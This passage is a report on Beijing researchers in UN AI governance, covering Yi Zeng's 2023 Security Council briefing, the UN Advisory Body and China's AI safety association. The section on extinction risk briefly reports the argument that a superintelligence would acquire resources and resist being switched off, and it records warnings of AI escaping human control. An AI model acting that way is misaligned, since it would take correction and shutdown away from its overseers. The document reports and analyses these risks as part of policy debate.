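# Beijing AI safety researchers at the United Nations and in the China AI Safety and Development Association

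## The institutes, the people and the three kinds of international seat

Researchers from Beijing take part in the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), in which governments, United Nations bodies and expert groups try to agree on how to develop and use the technology safely. They joined by three routes. In July 2023 the UN Security Council invited Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to brief it on AI. That October the UN Secretary-General appointed Zeng and Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor, to his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). In February 2025 eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network whose members present it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Two Beijing research institutes belong to it: the Institute of Automation,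 where Zeng made his career, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

The three routes differ in who picks the participants and whom they speak for. "China's representatives" is the wrong term for the whole group, because participants on two of the routes are not representatives.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests or helps reduce risks from AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the fullest outside study of CnAISDA. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the earliest of these bodies. IAPS's *Understanding the First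 Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They can find a dangerous flaw in a model, but they cannot forbid its release. (The European Union's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and apply sanctions, is a different sort of body.)

Such institutes usually do four things, the main one being testing. In an evaluation, they give an AI system a set of tasks to find out how it behaves and what it can do, for instance whether it would help a novice launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, some of it on "safety cases", the structured arguments in which a developer explains why its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They help write standards so that results from two laboratories testing the same model can be compared. Finally,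 they exchange methods with their counterparts abroad.

Much of that exchange takes place through a group of government institutes that first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the network completed technical guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The network's ten members, listed on the same page, do not include China.

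The word "safety" has meanwhile dropped out of several titles. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Chinese hardly distinguishes safety from security, because one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, points out in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that *anquan* also appears in the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". At an international AI summit, the meaning is clear from context. Inside China the word keeps both senses and carries political weight, since the balance between *anquan* and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. TC260, a committee in China's national standards body, uses both English words within a few lines of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which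 sets out to prevent "AI safety risks" while "putting equal emphasis on development and security".

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes a technical standard from the same committee under which testers check generative AI output for bias, privacy violations and compliance with political controls. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. The committee then began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, and the first draft of that standard left those risks out. So a reader can't tell from the word *anquan* alone how much a Chinese evaluation overlaps with a British safety evaluation.

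### Three institutes in Beijing

The Institute of Automation (CASIA) belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is part of the central state's research system. Safety is one of several areas it works on. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, a page on Zeng's laboratory's website, lists two units he directs at the institute: a laboratory for "brain-inspired" AI, whose design borrows from the workings of the brain, and an international research centre for AI ethics and governance. The institute also leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems that surpass human abilities in line with human intentions. Liu Chao is the key laboratory's deputy director.

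BAAI builds large AI models, and Elmgren and Guest class it as a government-backed institute at the cutting edge of development. LabIndex's *BAAI*, an unsigned directory entry, dates the institute's founding to November 2018 and names the Beijing municipal government and the city's Haidian District as its backers, although BAAI is legally a private non-profit. An unsigned entry is thin evidence for these details. BAAI also tests models through its FlagEval platform, which includsome safety tests. Elmgren and Guest judge, though, that its largest contribution to safety has probably been as a host. Its annual conference has included a dedicated AI safety forum, with foreign speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. BAAI has also worked closely with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mostly Chinese and Western scientists. One obstacle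 to wider contact is that the US Commerce Department has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named there.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is the youngest of the three and the only one that exists for safety work. It launched in September 2024 with Zeng as its head. It is a municipal body, though its short name, Beijing-AISI, can make it sound like China's national institute. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to a profile by Liu Chao Lab, and it draws research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, several universities and a ministry think tank, with companies such as RealAI as partners. Beijing-AISI says it monitors risks, builds evaluation systems for AI ethics and safety, and develops "Safe AI Foundational Models". Singer and colleagues write a little more cautiously that it functions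 like an AISI for the municipality and "appears" to run safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models. From these descriptions, it looks more like a safety institute than the Institute of Automation or BAAI does, but they are on CnAISDA's list of eight members and Beijing-AISI is not. DigiChina noted its absence within days of the list's appearance.

### Yi Zeng and Zhang Linghan

Yi Zeng (Zeng Yi in Chinese name order) works on brain-inspired AI and on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. He has held so many posts at once that the choice of title can affect how readers interpret what he says. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as a professor at the Institute of Automation, director of the superalignment laboratory, dean of Beijing-AISI and founding director of a Center for Long-term AI. Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng* records that he also founded a research centre for AI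 ethics at BAAI and served as a chief scientist at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. These posts tie him, at one time or another, to three of CnAISDA's eight members and to Beijing-AISI, a municipal institute that is not a member.

His advisory posts are just as mixed, covering both international organisations and his own government. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists him on an expert group of the World Health Organization since 2019 and on one at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, since 2020, so he already had experience with the UN system when the Security Council invited him. It also lists him on a national AI governance committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology since 2019, and on the AI committee of a national ethics body since 2020.

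Zeng's main employer seems to have changed within the past year. In November 2025, Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* still introduced him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose AI safety programme he co-leads, listed him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI in an earlier report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Its November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, lists him at Beijing-AISI and Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, with no mention of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Institute of Automation is the right affiliation for the events of 2023 to 2025.

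Zhang Linghan is a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, also in Beijing. She works in law, not at a laboratory or safety institute, and her university is not a member of CnAISDA. China's safety institutes therefore did not send her to the UN Advisory Body. They could not have sent Zeng either, because the Advisory Body began work on 26 October 2023, a few days before Britain and the United States announced the world's first AISIs and almost a year before Beijing-AISI opened.

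### Who chooses, and for whom the holder speaks

The UN distinguishes between a person and the capacity in which they speak. For example, James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the Security Council meeting of 18 July 2023. Before giving his country's views, he announced that he would speak as the representative of the United Kingdom, and afterwards he said he was resuming his functions as the Council's president. Someone acting in a "personal capacity" speaks or serves as an individual, not on behalf of a government or an employer.

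Zeng spoke that day as a briefer. The president invited him and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which lets the Council invite people it considers competent to supply information. The choice was the Council's, not Beijing's. Zeng opened by offering "my personal view". The official record, UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), prints a country's name in brackets after each delegate's name, as in "Mr. Zhang Jun (China)", but prints nothing after Zeng's or Clark's. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, gave China's position in a separate speech and thanked both briefers for their insights. UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024) shows that the Council used the same rule in December 2024 to invite Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist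 at Meta. Being invited under this rule did not make Zeng, Clark or LeCun an envoy of any government.

The Secretary-General chose the members of the Advisory Body. The UN Secretariat's open call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, let experts nominate themselves and asked for people to serve "in their personal capacity". More than 2,000 nominations came in for 39 places, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The Secretariat also promised a geographically representative membership, which probably explains some of the confusion about whom members represented. Coming from China may well have helped a candidate get a seat, but it gave them no authority to speak for China. Members did not represent their organisations either, according to the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

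There is fair reason not to read "personal" as "independent", because Chinese academics work close to the state. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that professors often serve as the main conduits for policy ideas. Zeng sits on government committees, and Liu Chao Lab's profile of Beijing-AISI says that the institute "amplifies China's voice". None of this is evidence that officials wrote or cleared what Zeng told the Council. Because he spoke in a personal capacity, his words did not commit China, and its ambassador could have rejected all his proposals without going back on anything China had said.

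In CnAISDA, by contrast, the seat belongs to institutions, and the claim to represent China is explicit. The network's website, as quoted by DigiChina, describes the association as "representing China" in dealings with similar bodies abroad. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, used nearly the same words at the launch in Paris. The phrase still appeared in July 2026 in the same institute's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

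Who conferred that role is much less clear. The Tsinghua institute's accounts describe a joint initiative of the member institutions, supported by the Chinese government, but do not name the official or ministry that approved the list. The government's support is fairly well established. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed it, though the article calls the relationship ambiguous. In February 2025, DigiChina saw no clear sign that the association was a government office. Four months later, Singer and colleagues could only suggest which department might be behind it.

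Backing is weaker than a mandate. A foreign institute that reaches an understanding with CnAISDA can assume that Beijing approves of the conversation, but not that any ministry has agreed to the result. The association's claim also doesn't automatically extend to professors at its member institutes. DigiChina found that the association's website named ten "experts" at the launch but gave no role for any of them.

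## The Security Council briefing of July 2023

Britain held the presidency of the Security Council in July 2023. The presidency changes hands every month, and the country that holds it can add a subject to the programme. In an interview on 27 June for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, said that the foreign secretary would chair a briefing on AI on 18 July, and that Britain would invite the Secretary-General "along with two AI experts", whom he did not name. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), identified them in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Institute of Automation.

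The briefing was part of a wider British campaign, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. In March the British government had published a white paper on AI, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the AI safety summit that took place at Bletchley Park in November. The briefing was the Council's first formal meeting on AI, although the subject had come up in May 2021 at an informal meeting on emerging technologies held by China, Kenya and Mexico.

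Woodward's letter included a concept note, the short paper in which a presidency explains what a meeting is for. In it, Britain listed uses of AI, such as monitoring ceasefires and forecasting where people will have to flee, and dangers, such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and help with designing weapons of mass destruction. Britain also passed on a warning from "many leading experts" that more general AI, not yet developed, might endanger humanity, so the note had already raised the topic when Zeng spoke of extinction. The note ended with questions for members, and the working group Zeng proposed was an answer to one of them: how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts worse.

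Neither Kariuki nor Woodward explained why Britain wanted these two people. Britain may have paired an American company with a Chinese state academy to match its repeated talk of "inclusive" cooperation, but that is a guess.

According to the verbatim record, UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Cleverly opened the session at 10.05 a.m. and invited both men under rule 39, without a vote or objection. The Council formally issues such invitations, but in practice the presidency chooses the speakers. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began a later briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024), by thanking the American secretary of state, who was chairing that day, for inviting her. So Britain, which held the presidency in July 2023, chose Zeng, and the other fourteen members, including China, accepted the choice.

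### From a lack of understanding to a limit on decisions

Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first and announced plans for the Advisory Body. Clark spoke next, then Zeng. Zeng began by saying that most projects applying AI to the UN's development goals concern education and health care, and very few concern biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted governments to use AI to detect disinformation and defend networks, not to create disinformation or attack networks.

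Much of the speech rests on Zeng's next claim, that current AI, including the generative systems of mid-2023, consists of tools that "seem intelligent but have no real understanding". He argued that people therefore cannot trust it as a responsible agent in their decisions. He said AI should not make life-and-death decisions directly or conduct diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries. He also said it should not pretend to be human, and objected even to chatbots that write "I think", because in his view a model contains no "I".

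He asked for human control of weapons that is "adequate, effective and responsible". He did not define those words, but he gave cognitive overload as an example of what they exclude. An officer who has to approve more machine recommendations than anyone could examine has only nominal control.

Zeng's last point was about nuclear weapons. A boy had once asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save the Earth from an asteroid. Zeng thought the idea was risky and scientifically doubtful, but that it at least used AI to solve a problem for humankind. He said humans should always keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Guterres (2023) had urged agreement on the same principle minutes earlier, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*.

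Zeng argued that AI should not make life-and-death decisions because it lacks understanding. He argued for keeping AI out of diplomacy for a separate reason, that it might exploit and amplify human failings such as deception and distrust. He did not cite AI's lack of understanding when he discussed nuclear weapons.

Even where the deduction applies, it needs further support. A car's airbag controller saves lives by deciding within milliseconds whether to fire, though it understands nothing, so a lack of understanding doesn't by itself disqualify a machine from acting when lives are at stake. Zeng has a better case in war, for a reason that Malta's ambassador gave later that morning. The law of armed conflict requires a soldier to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh expected harm against military advantage, and she did not believe that machines could make such judgements. A soldier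 has to answer many questions, some of them new, rather than the single narrow one that an airbag controller handles.

Zeng's argument would not apply to a future AI system that did understand, yet his "always" about nuclear weapons allows no exceptions. Brazil's ambassador quoted a principle that would support Zeng's conclusions better than his own premise does. The principle, which the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons approved in 2019, is that humans stay responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That holds however capable the machines become.

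### Two arguments for extinction risk

Both near-term and long-term AI, Zeng told the Council, carry a risk of causing human extinction. He gave a different reason for each.

Zeng argued that, in the near term, people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such an AI would not even know what humans, life and death are. Both can be true, since software tuned to hold attention can exploit its users without understanding why its methods work. But this falls well short of showing how AI could cause extinction. A system with no idea of death has no reason of its own to stop short of killing everyone, but that doesn't explain why it would start. Zeng would also have needed to identify a means by which AI could kill on an enormous scale and something to set it off, and to explain why people would fail to stop it. His remark about human weakness partly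 addresses the last point, because manipulated people might hand over control or turn on each other. He left the rest open. Other speakers mentioned possible means, with Clark talking about biological weapons and Guterres about links between AI and nuclear arms. Those dangers come mainly from human misuse or accident, though, and would exist whether or not the AI understood anything.

Zeng's long-term argument starts from almost the opposite assumption, that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, would presumably understand a great deal. He worried that nobody has given it "any practical reasons" to protect humankind, and that finding them may take decades. This concern is about motive, so rejecting his view of today's chatbots does not answer it.

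This argument also has a gap, because a superintelligence with no reason to protect people may have no reason to harm them either. AI safety researchers usually fill it by arguing that a system pursuing almost any large goal would try to acquire resources and resist being switched off, so its indifference to humans could be deadly. Zeng instead said that his group's preliminary research suggested people may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He probably meant that a superintelligence would learn how to treat humans from how they treat weaker creatures, but he did not explain this, and as it stands the idea is more a hope than an argument.

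Council members responded cautiously. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister favoured a treaty to govern AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Albania's ambassador referred to "more alarmist" voices who warn about the fate of civilisation. Ecuador's ambassador came closest to Zeng's long-term worry, describing alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI's discoveries serve people rather than destroy them.

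### The speech as Zeng published it

Zeng (2023) published a second version of the speech, *AI for the good of international peace and security*, on his research centre's website, and the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times printed it on 19 July. Both versions follow the same order and contain the same proposals, but the wording differs in several places, so quotations from Zeng may vary depending on the version used.

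The published text describes control of weapons as "sufficient, effective and responsible", while the verbatim record has "adequate" instead of "sufficient", a minor difference. The UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, also has "sufficient". Zeng probably said "sufficient" and an editor of the official record changed it.

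The difference in the diplomacy passage matters more. The published text warns that automated negotiation could be catastrophic for mankind but omits the reason, which concerned deception and distrust. Its wording on extinction is starker than the record's, because it speaks of AI "replacing" humankind as well as destroying it. It also omits the opening sentence in which Zeng offered the Council his "personal view". Phrases like "in my opinion" remain later in the text, but Global Times readers saw a Security Council briefing by a professor of the Chinese Academy of Sciences without the plain disclaimer that diplomats heard at the start.

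Publication in a state-run newspaper shows that Chinese editors were willing to print warnings of human extinction from AI.

The press summary is less reliable than either text. It reports that Mozambique noted "credible evidence" that AI poses a real risk, but the minister had only said what should happen if such evidence appeared.

### Zeng beside China's ambassador

Zhang Jun spoke after four other governments and set out five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use.

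| Subject | Zeng, in a personal capacity | Zhang, for China |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Human control of every AI-enabled weapon | No "autonomous machine killing"; humans must be able to press a pause button |
| Role of the UN | Central, in setting up a framework | Central, in coordinating governance |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans always take the final decision | No mention |
| Extinction and superintelligence | A risk in the near and the long term | No mention, but a warning about risks "beyond human control" |
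| Diplomacy by AI | Opposed | No mention |
| The Council's next step | Consider an expert working group | Study the use and effects of AI in conflicts |
| Testing of AI systems | No mention | Evaluation over a system's whole life cycle |
| National rules | No mention | Each country may build a system suited to its own conditions |
| Technology restrictions | No mention | Opposed, along with "exclusive small clubs" |

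Zeng and Zhang agreed on broad points. Nearly everyone in the chamber wanted humans in control of weapons, and most wanted a large role for the UN, so the overlap is weak evidence that the two men coordinated. Zeng's closing appeal to "a shared future for all" does sound like President Xi Jinping's slogan about a community with a shared future for mankind, which Zhang also used. But a scholar in Beijing would know that slogan without anyone suggesting it to him.

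The differences are more informative. Zhang complained that some developed countries were blocking other countries' technological progress to preserve their own dominance. An English version of his speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), refers instead to "a certain developed country", which makes it clearer that he meant the United States. Zeng did not raise the subject. If Beijing had drafted his briefing, it would be odd to omit its main grievance and include human extinction. This is a reason to take "personal view" at face value, but not a decisive one, since a government might also want a friendly scientist who stays out of its disputes.

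Clark focused instead on what humans don't understand, saying that people build AI systems as if they were building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". He pointed out that in July 2023 there were no standards for testing frontier systems, the most capable ones of the day, for misuse or safety flaws, so governments had to rely on companies that knew more than they did. His remedy was measurement, and he argued that any sensible regulation would start with the ability to test a system for a particular capability or flaw.

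Governments gave this task to their AI safety institutes a few months later, but it fits poorly with Zeng's approach. On Clark's view, a government might let a system do more once it has passed the right tests. Zeng's prohibitions don't depend on test results, and he never mentioned testing. China's ambassador called for evaluation over the whole life cycle, so he was closer to Clark than to Zeng on this point.

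### The working group that never came

Zeng's most concrete request was that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He argued that experts could work together more flexibly and scientifically, would agree more easily on technical matters, and could then help members make decisions. He did not say who would sit on the group, who would appoint them or what they would report. In the two hours of debate that followed, no member took up the idea. Switzerland's ambassador quoted Zeng on a different subject, AI that pretends to be human. Zhang's suggestion of in-depth studies came closest, but he did not connect it with Zeng.

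Three speeches show the obstacles. Brazil warned against treating AI too much as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. Ghana said that the Council should not frame principles alone. Russia, a permanent member with a veto, questioned why the meeting was being held in the Council. Its representative wanted a professional discussion with scientific expertise, but said that this was already under way in specialised forums and that duplicating it would be counterproductive.

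Zeng had assumed that the obstacle was technical disagreement. Experts may well agree faster than diplomats on what a model can do, but they can't settle whether the Council should take up AI, because that is a dispute about jurisdiction.

Members were still divided over the Council's role before a debate in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The same organisation's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) counted 23 thematic meetings on technology since 2016, nearly two-thirds of them informal. The Council had no dedicated agenda item on the subject and no regular reporting, so each discussion depended on a member's initiative. It had adopted only one text on technology as a theme in its own right, an October 2024 statement drafted by Switzerland, in which members pledged to take scientific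 advances into account more systematically. Estonia had drafted an earlier statement, on cybersecurity, in 2021 but gave up after consulting the other members, partly because some feared that a Council text would pre-empt talks in the General Assembly.

Security Council Report recommended that members establish an "Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security". This suggests that no such group existed and that Zeng's proposal had produced nothing as of March 2026. The two ideas may be similar by coincidence, since an expert group is an obvious suggestion for a body with few experts.

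Six months later, *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found that the Council still lacked structured access to technical expertise on AI. It concluded that a dedicated subsidiary body would require a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. It advised the Council to make better use of its existing tools, for instance by holding recurring briefings.

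On 31 December 2025, four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and security outside the Council's formal procedures. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the four were careful to take no position on how to govern AI.

Meanwhile, the work has moved to the General Assembly, much as Brazil and Ghana wanted. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel on AI and proposed the first UN meeting on military AI, a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

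### Who has briefed the Council since

The Council has continued to hear from experts. Three formal meetings on AI have followed the British one, each organized by a different presidency. Albania and the United Arab Emirates also held an informal meeting on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece led another in April 2025.

Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced on the eve of the December 2024 meeting that the United States had chosen Li and Yann LeCun of Meta as briefers. LeCun contradicted Zeng on the near term. According to the United Nations summary, he saw no evidence that current forms of AI posed any existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. This does not affect Zeng's argument about superintelligence. A lack of evidence also does not prove safety, particularly when it concerns only one year's systems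 and more capable ones keep arriving.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on 24 September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that members were divided as before, with some favouring central governance and others national rules. The experts were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI and now one of its best-known critics, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi.

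France's meeting of 23 September 2026 had the most prominent speakers. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by Shang and Tan (2026) for China's state news agency, names Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, and three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four agreed that rapid progress brings risks and is hard to regulate. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Bengio warned of AI that operates outside human control, and Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that he asked governments to license frontier AI. His warning was related to Zeng's, which had been the most drastic of the 2023 briefing.

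Governments' positions had changed less. China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia again wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

Guterres addressed a further debate on technology and conflict on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common methods of evaluating AI risks, which is close to what Clark had wanted. He also insisted that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, as he and Zeng had both urged in 2023.

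Zeng was the only expert from a Chinese institution to brief any of the four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Rule 39 gives no expert a standing seat, and each presidency draws up its own list of briefers. The lists drawn up by the United States, South Korea and France included no one from China.

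## The UN advisory body on AI and the bodies that followed it

The Security Council never took up Zeng's working group, but the UN Secretariat was already planning an expert group of its own. Guterres had proposed one in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and on 26 October 2023 he announced the group's 39 members at a press conference in New York. Zeng and Zhang Linghan were the two members from China.

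### One year and two reports

Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI were to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements, under terms of reference printed at the back of the body's final report. The terms gave them no power to make rules, inspect a company or test a model. They had to give Guterres and the UN's member states a first report by the end of December 2023 and a second by the end of August 2024, in which they could set out plans for a new international AI agency. Their appointment ran for a year unless Guterres extended it. Donors covered the costs, and a small secretariat in the office of the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported the work.

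The terms also required members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". A group given that instruction is unlikely to propose many binding rules for companies, and none of the seven recommendations it eventually made would have bound any company.

Experts could nominate themselves through the public call, but Guterres also chose from nominations by governments, so China's government may have nominated Zeng, Zhang, both or neither. The announcement of the names, United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), lists a post and a country for nearly every member, but no nominators. "Personal capacity" describes how members served after their appointment and doesn't show who suggested them.

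The phrase fit some members awkwardly. Omar Sultan Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Serving ministers can hardly set aside their governments' policies when discussing global rules. As academics, Zeng and Zhang had less of this problem than the ministers, although Zeng also sat on government committees.

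The UN listed members by nationality, so the country labels also do not show how many worked for American companies. Manyika appears under Zimbabwe, OpenAI's Mira Murati under Albania, a Microsoft employee under New Zealand, and a Hugging Face employee under India. No Chinese company had a seat. The UN described Zeng as the director of a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang as a professor at an institute of data law. BAAI had nobody on the list, although Zeng had founded an ethics centre there.

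Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI divided the work among five groups, which dealt with opportunities, risks, norms and values, international institutions, and the compatibility of different countries' rules. The body listed these groups in its interim report but did not say who sat on each. According to the United Nations, members wrote that report in under two months, consulted for five months and produced the final report in under three. The consultation included 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, and over 250 written submissions. Members met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and Gill's office visited China in April 2024.

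As part of the consultation, Gill's office asked 348 experts in May 2024 how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm from AI would become substantially worse within 18 months. On a scale from one to five, damage to the integrity of information averaged 4.28 among respondents from the UN's Western group of countries and 4.13 among the rest. "Unintended autonomous actions" by AI systems, the item nearest to Zeng's worry about superintelligence, averaged 2.95 and 3.28, placing it in the bottom two for both groups.

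These figures are a weak guide to expert opinion. Gill's office invited people from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, and 72 respondents were American and 14 were Chinese. The 18-month horizon also excluded the concerns of anyone who thought a loss of control was likely but further off. Still, the figures help to explain why the final report focuses on near-term problems.

### What needs doing, from soft to hard

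In the interim report of December 2023, members put off the question of institutions and asked what international governance would have to do. They began with five principles that few governments would publicly oppose: governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop together with rules on data, work through a universal network of institutions, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

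The seven functions that follow are more useful. Members arranged them by "hardness", meaning roughly how much authority an institution would need to carry them out. The softest was a regular scientific assessment of where AI is heading, perhaps every six months, modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Next came making national rules compatible under a global framework, then harmonising technical standards and safety frameworks. Members also wanted countries to help each other use AI and to pool talent, computing power and data. The second hardest function was monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, and the hardest was holding governments and companies to agreed norms, possibly binding ones.

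Members estimated that the UN could set up scientific assessments within six to twelve months, but that enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" would take more than three years. The scientific assessments took longer to set up than they estimated, since the General Assembly did not appoint a scientific panel until 26 months after the interim report.

In one passage, members suggested linking AI safety institutes, then only weeks old, in a network so that countries would not end up with competing safety frameworks and inconsistent standards. They also cautioned against pursuing technical compatibility while neglecting other norms. Governments formed the International Network the following November, but without China, home to many of the companies that build leading models. Without China, the network can align its own members' tests but can't prevent a separate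 Chinese framework from developing.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

By September 2024 the members had turned the functions into proposals for institutions. In the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, they argued that existing efforts left out most of the world. Seven countries had joined all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's statement and the Bletchley Declaration, while 118 had joined none. China had joined some but not all. The members also found poor coordination between initiatives and too little follow-through on promises. Their seven recommendations were meant to address these problems.

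| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses for the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerge |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and, if they choose, share details of serious AI incidents |
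| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate how good they are and identify gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs |
| Global fund for AI | Collect money and contributions in kind to give poorer countries access to computing, data sets, models and testing tools |
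| Global AI data framework | Agree definitions and principles for training data, including records of its origin, and draft model agreements for sharing it across borders |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six, advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the UN's agencies |

The standards exchange addresses the lack of shared definitions, which the word *anquan* illustrates. By mid-2024 the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 standards related to AI, yet members found no agreed definition of common terms such as "fairness", "transparency" or "safety". A register could record that a Chinese tester and a British one mean different things by a safe model, but it could not make either of them change the test.

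Three of the proposals (the network, the fund and the data framework) concern unequal resources more than danger. Members spoke of putting "a floor under the AI divide", but did not promise poorer countries the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to buy. The AI office would focus on civilian uses, and one of its early topics would be how countries set risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

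Members also considered the agency mentioned in their terms of reference but decided not to recommend creating it for the time being. They thought the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was a poor fit. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and on plants that states largely control, while AI is spread across companies and countries and has many uses.

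Members said their view might change, and governments might need an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if there were a prospect of developers building uncontrollable systems, if systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. They conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for the threat to appear, so they proposed that the scientific panel keep watch. That helps only if the panel can recognise the danger early and governments are willing to act on a warning.

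### What Zhang said and what both members signed

Two weeks after her appointment, Zhang discussed the Advisory Body's work in Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). She said one of its roles was to advise on a possible global AI institution, but that it was too early to say what kind countries would accept. She thought arrangements within the UN were most likely to build consensus.

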